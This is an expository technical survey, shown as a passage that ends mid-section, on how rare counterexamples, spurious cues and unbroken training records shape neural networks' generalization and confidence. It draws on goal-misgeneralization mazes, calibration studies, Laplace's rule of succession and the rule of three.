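### Making rare conflict levels common

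An average gives a rare failure little weight, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried choosing training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return that the agent gets. For behaviour π on level θ, the regret is

G(π; θ) = maxπ′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and π′ ranges over all possible behaviours. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret on ordinary levels but a great deal on conflict levels where it could have reached the cheese.

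In principle, training could minimise the agent's worst regret over all levels. If the agent receives the whole level as input, some behaviour is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. Any behaviour whose worst regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore average regret of at most ε on any mixture of those levels, however common conflict levels become. This is the second theorem, and it rules out the corner-seeking mouse whenever the mouse's regret exceeds ε on at least one conflict level.

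In practice, the method keeps a store of high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. If it generates 10,000 levels and ten are conflict levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner will have by far the highest regret on those ten, so they stay in the store while most of the others drop out. Conflict levels can then make up a large part of the training, even though they were only 0.1% of the original set. As the mouse learns to look for the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and the method prioritizes them less.

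One version of the method could only reuse levels it had already generated, while the other could also randomly edit them. In Cheese in the Corner, both versions prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were conflict levels, a share at which ordinary training failed. When given exact regret values, the editing version was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

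The method cannot amplify conflict levels it never encounters. In the main experiments, edits could not turn an ordinary level into a conflict level, so the method failed when there were no conflict levels to begin with. It succeeded even then when edits could create conflict levels, but only because someone had chosen edits that could, for example, move the cheese out of the corner.

Regret is also hard to measure, because the best possible return is usually unknown. The researchers calculated exact values with a program that solved each maze. Their more practical estimate used the highest return the agent had ever achieved on the level. This estimate failed in Keys and Chests, where agents rarely did well on a conflict level by chance. If an agent has never opened all three chests quickly, its best return so far is low, so the level seems to offer little room for improvement. With this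 estimate, the editing version did worse than ordinary training.

Both versions also need a correct reward on every conflict level they find. The program had access to the cheese's location, so it could reward the mouse for reaching it. If nobody has noticed a regularity, the designers may not have decided what the agent should do when the regularity doesn't hold.

### Which exceptions help a classifier

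The kind of exception can matter more than the number of exceptions. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using three training sets that differed in which reviews contained the word "film". They tested it on reviews that combined "film" with one sentiment, a combination missing from all three sets.

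| Condition | "Film" in training reviews with the tested sentiment | "Film" in training reviews with the opposite sentiment | Accuracy on the missing combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Never | Always | 19.7% |
| Partial exposure | Never | Half the time | 30.1% |
| Zero shot | Never | Never | 84% |

With partial exposure, half of the reviews with the opposite sentiment lacked the word "film", providing very many counterexamples to the rule that reviews without "film" have the tested sentiment. But every training review that contained "film" still had the opposite sentiment. The network mostly continued to follow this half of the pattern, and accuracy rose by only about ten points.

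The network did much better when it had never encountered the word. Similarly, an image classifier trained on photographs of celebrities identified the sex of blond men correctly 60% of the time when its training data included blond women but no blond men. When Dasgupta and colleagues left out the blond women too, it was right 75% of the time. The more varied data lowered accuracy because the added photographs linked blond hair to women without any exceptions.

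These results depend on whether training includes conflict cases, in which the cue is present and the usual answer is wrong, and not on the strength of the correlation. Dasgupta and colleagues made another training set in which the cue and the label were as strongly correlated as with partial exposure, but some examples had the previously missing combination. Networks trained on it did about as well as in the zero-shot condition.

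Leaving a cue out of new training data may not stop a model from relying on it. *LEVI* (2024) gives a mathematical result on this, credited to Xue and colleagues (2023). Suppose a simple linear model multiplies the cue x₁ by a weight w₁. If x₁ is zero in every new example, as with the always-black corner pixel, fitting those examples does not change w₁. The model still relies on the cue when it returns, and only exceptions that contain the cue can correct this.

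### Counterexamples hidden in language data

Ordinary datasets can contain useful counterexamples by accident. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied the same task as McCoy and colleagues, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut is to say yes if the first sentence contains all the words of the second. Tu and colleagues found 727 counterexamples (about 0.2%) in a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs.

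These few counterexamples seem to explain much of the benefit of pretraining. On test cases where the shortcut fails, BERT scored 62.5% and a larger model, RoBERTa, scored 77.1%. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing. Tu and colleagues then removed training pairs for which the correct answer was no, starting with those whose sentences shared the most words. Most pretrained models fell to nearly the level of guessing, but removing the same number of pairs at random did not have this effect. Pretraining helped the models learn from a few counterexamples but did not remove the need for them.

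Accuracy fell most steeply only after Tu and colleagues had removed far more than the 727 strict counterexamples. They report that it fell to near guessing when they removed 6.4%, apparently of the whole training set, which would be about 25,000 pairs. Pairs that shared most but not all of their words, and so only partly broke the shortcut, may therefore have helped the model too.

Counterexamples helped much less on another task, which had about a third as many. The models had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, and the shortcut was to say yes if both contained the same words. The training set had 247 counterexamples among about 364,000 pairs. On difficult test pairs, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped, the best pretrained model scored 42.6%, compared with 40.6% for BERT without pretraining.

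Part of the reason is that these exceptions are harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on nearly 12,000 examples of each kind, all the models quickly reached 100% on the first task but had difficulty reaching about 90% on the second. A hard rule can therefore require far more than the few hundred counterexamples that can be enough for an easy one.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a more general account by Lovering and colleagues (2021), who found that two factors predict how much a feature influences a model's decisions: how easily the model can extract the feature after pretraining, and how much evidence later training provides. On this account, a counterexample has more effect when the correct cue is easy to extract. This fits Tu and colleagues' results and may help explain why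 different mazes needed different shares of conflict levels.

Counterexamples also take time to have an effect. BERT's accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping early would have missed much of the benefit, as with some of the bracket networks.

These language models are old, so figures such as 727 are a poor guide to how many exceptions a current model needs. In Tu and colleagues' tests on the first task, larger models with more pretraining made better use of the same few exceptions. If that trend has continued, current models may need fewer. The maze experiments from 2025 do not test this, because they used small agents without comparable pretraining.

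### How a few examples create a false cue

A model can learn a false rule about a new cue from far fewer examples than the number of mazes needed to correct one. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few training images from a single class, such as handwritten zeros. They then added the same pattern to test images and measured how many became more likely to receive that label, counting only rises in probability of more than 0.1 for a ten-class dataset.

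For a strong pattern of random noise spread over the whole image, three examples in a training set of 50,000 or 60,000 produced a clear increase, and in some cases one was enough. Small patterns in one place generally had less effect. Changing the networks' answers took more examples than shifting their probabilities, and accuracy on test images with the pattern began to fall further only at about 10 to 100 examples.

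Images of handwritten digits, whose corners are normally black, show why a few counterexamples can matter. If a tiny share of the training images are zeros with a bright square in one corner, they provide the only evidence about the weights on that corner's pixels, and all of it favors the label "zero". Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri examined a simple network trained on such images and found that the corner pixels had larger weights when there were more altered examples.

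The effect of a counterexample to an established cue depends on how common it is among examples that contain the cue, as well as on its share of the whole dataset, because every example in which the cue works reinforces it. In Cheese in the Corner, if one level in a hundred is a conflict level, where the corner is empty, the mouse still gets a reward for going to the corner in the other 99.

False cues can also come from ordinary photographs. Using pictures labelled by both object and setting, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. These ten images significantly increased how often the network gave that object's label to other things in the same setting in five of nine trials, and had no significant effect in the other four.

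In the experiments with added patterns, accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so testing on those images alone would not have revealed the problem. Weight decay and random noise in the training images both reduced the models' reliance on the false cue, but neither eliminated it.

These results fit the view that training leaves unseen cases undecided, so even a small amount of evidence can settle them. A Bayesian learner that strongly expected corner marks to be irrelevant would need more than three examples to overturn that expectation. The results don't fit the idea that a network needs extensive experience before it relies on a regularity.

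### Substitutes for labelled counterexamples

Without labelled counterexamples, a model can learn several rules that fit the training data and use other information to choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both classify every training image correctly, but they give different labels to a cow in the desert.

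Their method trains a network with two or more output layers, called heads. Every head must label the training images correctly. The network also receives unlabelled images from the setting where people will use it, and training pushes the heads' answers on these images to be statistically independent. For two heads with answers *a* and *b*, the penalty is their mutual information,

Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

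where p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images that receive that pair of answers.

Suppose the unlabelled images contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If one head identifies the animal and the other the background, each of the four pairs of answers occurs a quarter of the time. Every logarithm is then log 1, so the penalty is zero. If both heads identify the background, they always agree and the penalty is log 2. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because one head could rely on the same cue as the other and give the opposite answer on every unlabelled image. The penalty above would be log 2 in that case too.

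Someone must then choose a head. By default, Lee and colleagues asked for the correct labels of the 16 images on which the heads disagreed most, but in some experiments a single label was enough. When a false cue matched the label in every training example, their method did better with 4 new labels than two other methods did when they used 128 to adjust the model. A person can also choose without new labels by checking which parts of the image each head uses, but must know which parts should matter.

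The method reduces the need for labelled counterexamples, but it still needs unlabelled ones. If the new images showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, two heads that labelled them correctly would always agree, so the method could not distinguish one rule from the other.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their agent, ACE, trained on levels with the coin at the end and then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. ACE's algorithm compared the recordings from the two kinds of level and produced two possible goals, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person looked at one typical image for each goal and chose the coin.

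The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with random coin positions, using its own estimate of the chosen goal as the reward. It collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two goals, without any human choice, collected it in 65.42%. The person's choice added one bit of information, while most of the information came from the unlabelled levels, which showed that the coin was not always at the end.

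This evidence is promising but limited. The five researchers, two of whom worked for Aligned AI, tested the company's proprietary algorithm in only one game. The standard agent had no additional training on levels with random coin positions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The person had only two possible goals to choose from, which made the task easy. In a more complex setting, the intended goal might not be among the options.

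Another approach is to keep all the rules and ask a person whenever they give different answers. Shah, Varma and colleagues discuss this as a way to prevent goal misgeneralization. It needs no examples of such conflicts before the model is in use, because the person supplies the answer when one arises. But a system that acts only when every rule gives the same answer may ask for help too often to be useful. It can also fail to ask when it should, because rules that all rely on the same cue will give the same wrong answer.

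## What missing counterexamples do to a model's confidence

The longer a record runs without exceptions, the more confidence it justifies. A neural network trained on such a record also becomes confident, but its confidence depends largely on other things, such as how long it trained and how large each cue was. It can therefore be very confident about a case where the cues conflict, even though the record contains no such case.

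### What the record supports

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in 1774 how much confidence an unbroken record supports. Suppose an unknown share θ of dogs has four legs, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. For a given θ, the probability that *n* dogs in a row all have four legs is θⁿ. Averaged over all values of θ, this comes to 1/(n + 1) for *n* dogs and 1/(n + 2) for n + 1 dogs. After *n* four-legged dogs, the probability that the next one also has four legs is therefore

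[1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

and the probability that it doesn't is 1/(n + 2). This is Laplace's rule of succession. The probability of an exception is 10% after eight dogs, 1% after 98 and about one in a million after a million.

The rule holds only if the dogs are *exchangeable*, meaning that a sequence of dogs would be just as probable in any other order. A million dogs from breeders' catalogues are a poor guide to the dogs in a shelter, because the shelter dogs come from a different source. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses a harder case, the Goldbach conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. But those are the smallest even numbers, so it is debatable whether a vastly larger one counts as another draw from the same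 source.

A test made of conflict cases completely violates the condition, since researchers choose images in which the regularity fails. Even if only one dog in a million has five legs, every dog in the test may have five.

Laplace's starting assumption spreads probability evenly over all values of θ, so it gives zero probability to θ = 1, the value at which every dog has four legs. As a result, after a million four-legged dogs, the probability that the next million and one will all have four legs is only 1/2. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that nobody's beliefs work like this.

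In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the law itself some probability at the start. If that probability is *p*, and Laplace's assumption applies whenever the law is false, the probability of an exception after *n* successes is

(1 − p) / [(n + 2)(np + 1)].

With *p* = 1/2, this simplifies to 1/(n + 2)². One factor of 1/(n + 2) is the probability that the law is false, and the other is the probability that the next dog is an exception if the law is false.

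| Initial probability of the law | Probability of an exception after a million successes |
|---|---|
| 0 | About one in a million |
| 0.01 | About one in ten billion |
| 0.5 | About one in a trillion |
| 1 | 0 |

The choice of *p* affects how easily evidence can overturn the expectation. In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, a sharp photograph made "five" ten times as likely as "four" for a learner who initially gave five legs a probability of about one in a million. For a learner with the same record who started at one in a trillion, the same photograph would leave "four" 100,000 times as likely as "five", even though both learners update correctly.

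A single counterexample would make the two learners agree. It rules out the law, so both would then put the probability of another exception at 2/(n + 3), or about two in a million. For the learner who gave the law a probability of 1/2, the first counterexample matters far more than the second, because it raises the probability of an exception about two-millionfold, while the second would raise it only to about three in a million.

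The logician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, stressed that the rule uses only the record. He regarded its answers as minimum levels of confidence, which other knowledge could raise. Someone who understands how a dog's body develops has better grounds for expecting four legs than someone who has only counted dogs.

### How confidence grows during training

A neural network does not usually calculate its confidence from the number of training examples. For instance, a simple model of how many legs a dog has could use one adjustable number *z*, called a logit, and give the answer "four" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If every dog in the training data has four legs, the log loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−z)), so the average loss is the same for ten dogs as for ten million.

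Gradient descent changes *z* in the direction that reduces this loss. Let *t* be training time, measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. When the steps are small,

dz/dt = −d/dz log(1 + e^(−z)) = 1/(1 + e^z).

The right-hand side is also the probability that the model assigns to an exception, so the model learns more slowly as it becomes more confident, but it never stops learning. If *z* starts at 0, the solution is z + e^z = t + 1. Once *t* is large, e^z is close to *t*, so the probability of an exception is roughly 1/t. It is about 1% at t = 100 and 0.1% at t = 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model reaches 0.1% after 10,000 steps, however few dogs it has learned from.

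This can look like the rule of succession when a model passes through its data only once. If each step uses a batch of 100 dogs and the learning rate is 0.1, a million dogs provide 10,000 steps, and the probability of an exception again falls to about 0.1%. Doubling the number of dogs would halve that probability, but so would a second pass through the same million dogs, which adds no new evidence.

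A penalty on large values stops the growth. Adding (λ/2)z² to the average loss changes the equation to

dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^z) − λz,

and *z* settles where the two terms are equal. With λ = 0.001, this happens at about z = 5.2, where the probability of an exception is about 0.5%. With λ = 0.01 it is about 3.4%, and with λ = 0.0001 about 0.07%. Whoever sets λ has in effect set the model's final confidence, and neither more dogs nor more training will change it.

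A learner can account for the number of examples by adding up the losses instead of averaging them, while keeping the penalty fixed. With a penalty of z²/2, the probability of an exception then settles at about 0.5% for 1,000 dogs and 0.001% for a million. The second figure is about ten times what Laplace's rule gives, but it does depend on the number of examples.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of the unpenalized result for linear models trained on separable data, meaning data that some linear rule can classify without error. The weights grow without limit, in proportion to log *t* after *t* training steps, and the training loss falls as 1/*t*. The paper sums the loss over examples, so more examples speed up the growth in its version.

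They also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs without a penalty on the weights. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, the network's error rate on held-out photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average log loss on them more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because it became far more confident in the mistakes it still made. If its mistakes accounted for nearly all the loss, the typical probability it gave to the correct label of a misclassified photograph fell from about 1.5% to about two in a million.

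Soudry and colleagues point out that this kind of rising loss does not mean the network's answers are getting worse, and they recommend using the error rate to decide when to stop training. That is good advice for someone who needs only the answers, but anyone who also relies on the model's confidence would do better to stop earlier. The loss also gives this warning only if the model makes some mistakes on the held-out data. If the regularity holds there too and the model gets everything right, the loss can keep falling.

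### Two cues that disagree for the first time

Growing confidence does no harm when the model is right. A linear model trained on two cues that always agree can show what happens when the cues later conflict. The cues are 3 and 1 for one class, and −3 and −1 for the other. The model's logit is a weighted sum of the two cues.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its cue. The larger cue is three times the size of the smaller one, so if both weights start at zero, its weight is always three times as large too. It therefore contributes nine times as much to the logit. Suppose training stops when the logit for the first class is 6.9, which means 99.9% confidence. The larger cue then contributes 6.21 and the smaller one 0.69. If the smaller cue changes sign in a new example, the logit becomes 6.21 − 0.69 = 5.52, and the model is still 99.6% confident in the class that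 the larger cue indicates.

The result depends heavily on the relative size of the cues. In each row of this table, the model is 99.9% confident when the cues agree.

| Size of larger cue relative to smaller | Split of the logit | Logit when the cues conflict | Confidence in the larger cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 2.65 | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 4.14 | 98.4% |
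| 3 | 9 to 1 | 5.52 | 99.6% |

The training data contain no conflicts in any of these cases, so they give no more reason to trust one cue in the last row than in the first. The cues may differ in size only because of their units. The number for a length in feet is a little over three times the number for the same length in metres. If both cues were equally large lengths in metres, converting one to feet would raise the model's confidence in that cue from 50% to more than 99%.

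Further training makes the model more confident about cases it has never seen, in which the cues conflict. When the logit for agreeing cues reaches 13.8, the model gives an exception a probability of one in a million. At that point, if one cue is three times as large as the other, the model is 99.998% confident when they conflict. Its confidence stays at 50% only if the cues are exactly equal in size.

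A penalty on the weights limits their total but does not change how that total is divided among them. If the penalty is 0.001 times half the sum of the squared weights, confidence in the conflict case settles at about 99.7%. With a penalty a hundred times as strong, it is still about 94%.

The usual ways of expressing doubt about which rule is right may not help here either. One is to train several copies of the model from different starting weights and check whether they disagree. But if the starting weights are small, every copy of this model ends up with nearly the same split, so they all confidently choose the larger cue. Soudry and colleagues' theorem implies that the split approaches 9 to 1 from any starting weights, though slowly. Agreement between the copies is therefore evidence about the training method's inductive bias and doesn't show which cue is right.

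A different training method can produce a different level of confidence from the same data. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight, did not settle on the same direction as ordinary gradient descent. If a method changed both weights by equal amounts at every step, the larger cue would contribute only three times as much as the smaller one. Confidence in the conflict case would then be about 97% instead of 99.6%.

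This calculation explains how a deep network could be highly confident in a case that its training data left undecided. It can't predict how confident the network will be, because cues in a deep network have no single size.

### Confidence on unfamiliar kinds of familiar things

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (August 2026) measured something similar in image classifiers. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu trained networks to recognize broad categories, such as dogs, big cats and fungi, from photographs of only some of the kinds in each category, then tested the networks on the remaining kinds. The correct label was always one the network had learned, and the photographs were of ordinary quality.

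A network trained on three kinds of big cat can identify big cats by any feature that those three share and other animals lack. The feature has no counterexamples in the training data, but a fourth kind of big cat may not have it. Not every new kind breaks such a regularity, however, and the study did not identify which regularities failed.

The largest benchmark, IN-25, had 25 categories, with 383 kinds used in training and 3,872 held back. Two smaller ones, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, each had two kinds per category for training and two for testing. The fourth, iNat-25, used 25 biological orders, with 3,427 species in training and another 3,427 held back. A fifth, built from CIFAR-100, served as a check on small images. The researchers trained up to five types of network on each benchmark from random weights.

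Su and colleagues studied the network ResNet-50 most closely. On the kinds left out of training, its accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on every benchmark except iNat-25, where it fell by 7 to 13. Its average confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, familiar kinds | Accuracy, new kinds | Confidence, familiar kinds | Confidence, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
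| IN-25 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| iNat-25 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |

One possible explanation is that networks become overconfident whenever they lose accuracy. To test this, the researchers damaged photographs of the familiar kinds with 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity. For each type, they estimated the severity that would reduce accuracy as much as the new kinds had, then compared how much confidence fell. Averaged over the four benchmarks in the table, corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points, compared with 9.9 for new kinds.

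Matching the loss of accuracy matters because heavier damage would lower confidence more anyway. The researchers ran the comparison only on ResNet-50, and on iNat-25 they could match only three of the 15 types of corruption. Both changes left the network overconfident, since confidence fell by less than accuracy, but confidence fell less for unfamiliar animals in clear photographs than for familiar animals in corrupted ones.

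The averages hide large differences between categories. The IN-25 training data included 117 kinds of dog, and ResNet-50's accuracy was 98.7% on those kinds and 96.0% on new ones. The data included only three kinds of big cat, and accuracy fell from 96.0% on those to 5.3% on new ones, while average confidence on the new kinds was still about 86%. Across the 25 categories, overconfidence was generally lower when the training data included more kinds.

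A further experiment suggests that variety itself made the difference. Su and colleagues increased the number of kinds from one to four while keeping the number of training photographs per category fixed. Accuracy on new kinds rose from 26.1% to 45.8%. Calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was 31 points larger on new kinds than on familiar ones when the model trained on one kind, and 23 points larger when it trained on four.

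Laplace's rule of succession assumes independent observations, and photographs of the same three kinds of big cat are not independent evidence about a fourth kind. If each kind counts as one success, the rule gives a probability of 1/5 that the next kind will be an exception. That is still far too low for big cats, but it is much higher than the network's confidence implied.

### Why later corrections help only in part

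A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides a network's logits by a constant, *T*. Values above 1 lower the confidence without changing the answers. A developer chooses *T* so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples. For these examples, Su and colleagues used new photographs of the familiar kinds, since a developer would have no photographs of the unfamiliar ones.

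On IN-25, correcting ResNet-50's confidence with a single constant reduced its calibration error to 1.4 points on familiar kinds, but the error on new kinds fell only from 21.7 points to 17.8. On iNat-25, where the method helped most, the error on new kinds fell from 19.3 points to 8.3. A more flexible correction, with separate adjustments for each category, usually did worse on new kinds than the single constant. Held-out data on which the network makes no mistakes would be even less useful for correcting its confidence on new kinds.

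The researchers also chose *T* using the new kinds and their correct labels, which nobody could do in practice. The best values rose from 1.2–1.7 to about 2–3, and the calibration error on new kinds fell to between 2 and 5 points. But the same values raised the error on familiar kinds to about 10 points, because the network's confidence on them was too low. To apply each value to the right photographs, a system would have to identify which ones showed new kinds.

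Even the right temperature would do little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it divides every logit by the same constant. On the familiar kinds in IN-25, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, compared with 78% on the new kinds. A system that passed its least confident answers to a person would therefore miss more of its mistakes on the new kinds.

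Detecting the new kinds directly did not work well either. Su and colleagues treated low confidence as a sign of novelty and set the threshold to flag 5% of photographs of familiar kinds. This caught only 12% to 16% of photographs of new kinds on the three benchmarks derived from ImageNet, and 6% on iNat-25. Another method measured how far a photograph's internal representation lay from those of the training categories. It did slightly worse than chance, so the new kinds tended to look a little more typical than the familiar ones. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels learns to represent all members of a category alike, which removes the differences a detector needs.

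Pretraining helped more. When ResNet-50 had first learned the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories, new kinds lowered its confidence by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, while the loss of accuracy was similar in both cases. The difference in calibration error between new and familiar kinds fell from 19.2 points to 12.8. The distance-based detector also improved, ranking a new kind as more novel than a familiar one 75% of the time, up from 45%. Learning the 1,000 categories had presumably required the network to represent differences that the 25 broad labels did not. This is one experiment with one fairly small network, so it doesn't show how much the far broader pretraining of current models would help.

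### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Some earlier evidence suggests that networks become more cautious on strange inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move towards a single constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is close to the best prediction that a model could make without looking at the input at all,

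c* = argmin over c of (1/N) Σᵢ L(c, yᵢ),

where L is the loss and yᵢ is the correct answer to training example *i*. For a classifier trained with log loss, c* is the share of training examples with each label. With ten equally common classes, the best constant gives each class 10%, which is as cautious as a classifier can be.

The researchers tested eight datasets, and the unfamiliar inputs included noisy photographs, blurred faces, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new customers. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a second, simpler model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the main network's predictions usually came to the constant. The evidence from text is weaker because they kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and a network is often less confident about those anyway.

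Each layer of a network multiplies its input φ(x) by weights W and adds a constant *b*, giving Wφ(x) + b before the nonlinear step. Kang and colleagues argue that training makes the weights sensitive to directions in which the training inputs vary. A strange input tends to have less of its activity in those directions, so Wφ(x) is smaller. The effect builds up over several layers until the constants determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues removed the input's contribution at a late layer, the constants alone produced a prediction close to c*.

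The drift can be useful if the best constant output is a safe action. In one experiment, an agent earned 1 point for classifying a photograph correctly, −4 for a mistake and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, choosing one without looking at the photograph earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average, so the best constant policy is to decline. A network trained to predict these rewards declined more often as the photographs became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never declined, because no training label was "decline".

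A constant prediction is not always cautious, though. If a network has learned only to count dogs' legs, and every dog in training had four, the best constant prediction is "four" with complete confidence, so drifting towards it would strengthen the regularity. A network that counts legs on many kinds of animal would drift towards a mixture of their usual leg counts.

### Why a conflict case can escape the drift

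The two sets of results point in the same direction on the benchmarks the studies share, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, even though they seem to disagree overall. Kang and colleagues found that predictions for new kinds moved towards the constant. Su and colleagues also found that confidence fell, but they compared the fall with the loss of accuracy. For ResNet-18 on Living-17, confidence fell from 94.0% to 86.0% while accuracy fell from 90.1% to 61.4%, so a network can become less confident about new kinds and still be overconfident.

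The proposed mechanism also explains why conflict cases may cause little drift. The mechanism depends on the input failing to activate the network's learned features, and a conflict case can activate them fully. In the two-cue example, each cue still has its normal size and only the combination is new, so the model remains 99.6% confident. If a blur made the input look strange by reducing both cues to a tenth of their size, the logit would fall from 5.52 to 0.55 and the confidence to about 63%, even though the conflict would be the same.

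Kang and colleagues report two exceptions that fit this explanation, because the unusual inputs apparently strengthened a learned cue instead of weakening it. In one, they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier. The altered images produced stronger internal activity than the originals, and the predictions moved away from the constant. In the other, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. Blur moved its predictions towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. The researchers suspect that the network treated rough texture as wrinkles.

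A clear photograph of a five-legged dog shows fur, a head and four normal legs, all features a network would have learned from ordinary dogs. There is no obvious reason for the network's internal activity to shrink. If its predictions do not drift toward low confidence, its confidence will not indicate that the regularity has failed.

### Language models in conflict cases

There is little direct evidence about how confident language models are when something conflicts with what they have learned. The available studies mostly create this conflict by giving a model a text that contradicts a learned fact, and they do not separate facts that had no counterexamples in training from facts that had a few.

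Models often follow a written passage even when it contradicts what they know. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that models answered correctly on their own and added a passage with a wrong answer. Even when allowed to use their own knowledge, a Qwen model was then right only 8.2% of the time and a Llama model 12.0%. When the models also received notes of what they had known before reading the passage, Qwen's accuracy rose to 67.0% and Llama's to 32.2%. This is almost the reverse of the leg-counting results, where models gave the usual number of legs even when the picture showed a different number. Models' expectations may therefore be easier to overturn with a written claim than with an image. But these figures don't measure confidence, and a model could change its answer with either high or low confidence.

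In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models rated their own confidence, and the ratings depended heavily on how well known the subject was. The models typically gave a 5 for famous subjects and a 3 for obscure ones. Among the less certain items, those that a model had answered correctly beforehand received slightly higher ratings, but this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Fame predicted the ratings of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, better than whether the model had known the fact. For Claude, the two predicted the ratings about equally well.

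If newer models behave similarly, their stated confidence would be a poor guide to whether a regularity has been broken, because these regularities often concern very familiar things. A model might state high confidence in its count of a dog's legs because dogs are familiar, even if this dog has three. The study did not test such cases, so this is a guess.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded may be more informative for ordinary facts. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested 29 language models and found that most were overconfident. The best-calibrated confidence estimates accounted for inconsistency between answers to reworded questions. This method would help less with consistent errors, such as most of those about altered images in Vo and colleagues' tests.

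Training can also make confidence respond to evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, gave models different amounts of information about medical cases and about questions that required several facts. They trained each model's confidence to match how often it answered correctly with the information available. This reduced the Brier score by up to 60%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The trained models' confidence depended on which evidence they had, as well as how much. But the method learns from cases where the available evidence leads to wrong answers, and a training set contains no such cases for a regularity that never fails in it.

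## What a test without counterexamples can show

Developers usually test a model on examples they held back from its training data. If a regularity never fails in that data, it never fails in the test either, so a model that relies on it can get a perfect score. That score may accurately predict how the model will do on similar inputs, but it doesn't show how the model will do on conflict cases.

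### Why two different rules get the same score

Suppose one model counts the legs in a picture, and another answers "four" whenever it recognizes a dog. If both are otherwise perfect, they give different answers only in conflict cases, such as a picture of a three-legged dog. If conflict cases make up a share *q* of the source the test is drawn from, the second model's expected accuracy is lower than the first's by *q*. If the source never produces a conflict case, the two models get identical scores, however large the test is.

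Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Both models are certain to get a perfect score on such a test, so the result doesn't change the odds between the two rules. For example, the bracket networks all scored at least 99% on ordinary strings but followed different rules on conflict strings, and in CounterCount, the best model on ordinary images got fewer than half of the altered ones right.

Such a test still catches other faults. A model that had memorized its training photographs, for example, would do badly on new ones.

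### The rule of three

A clean test also limits how often the model can fail on inputs from the same source. As with the rare five-legged dogs, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate. The highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives

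n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. A model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials has a failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

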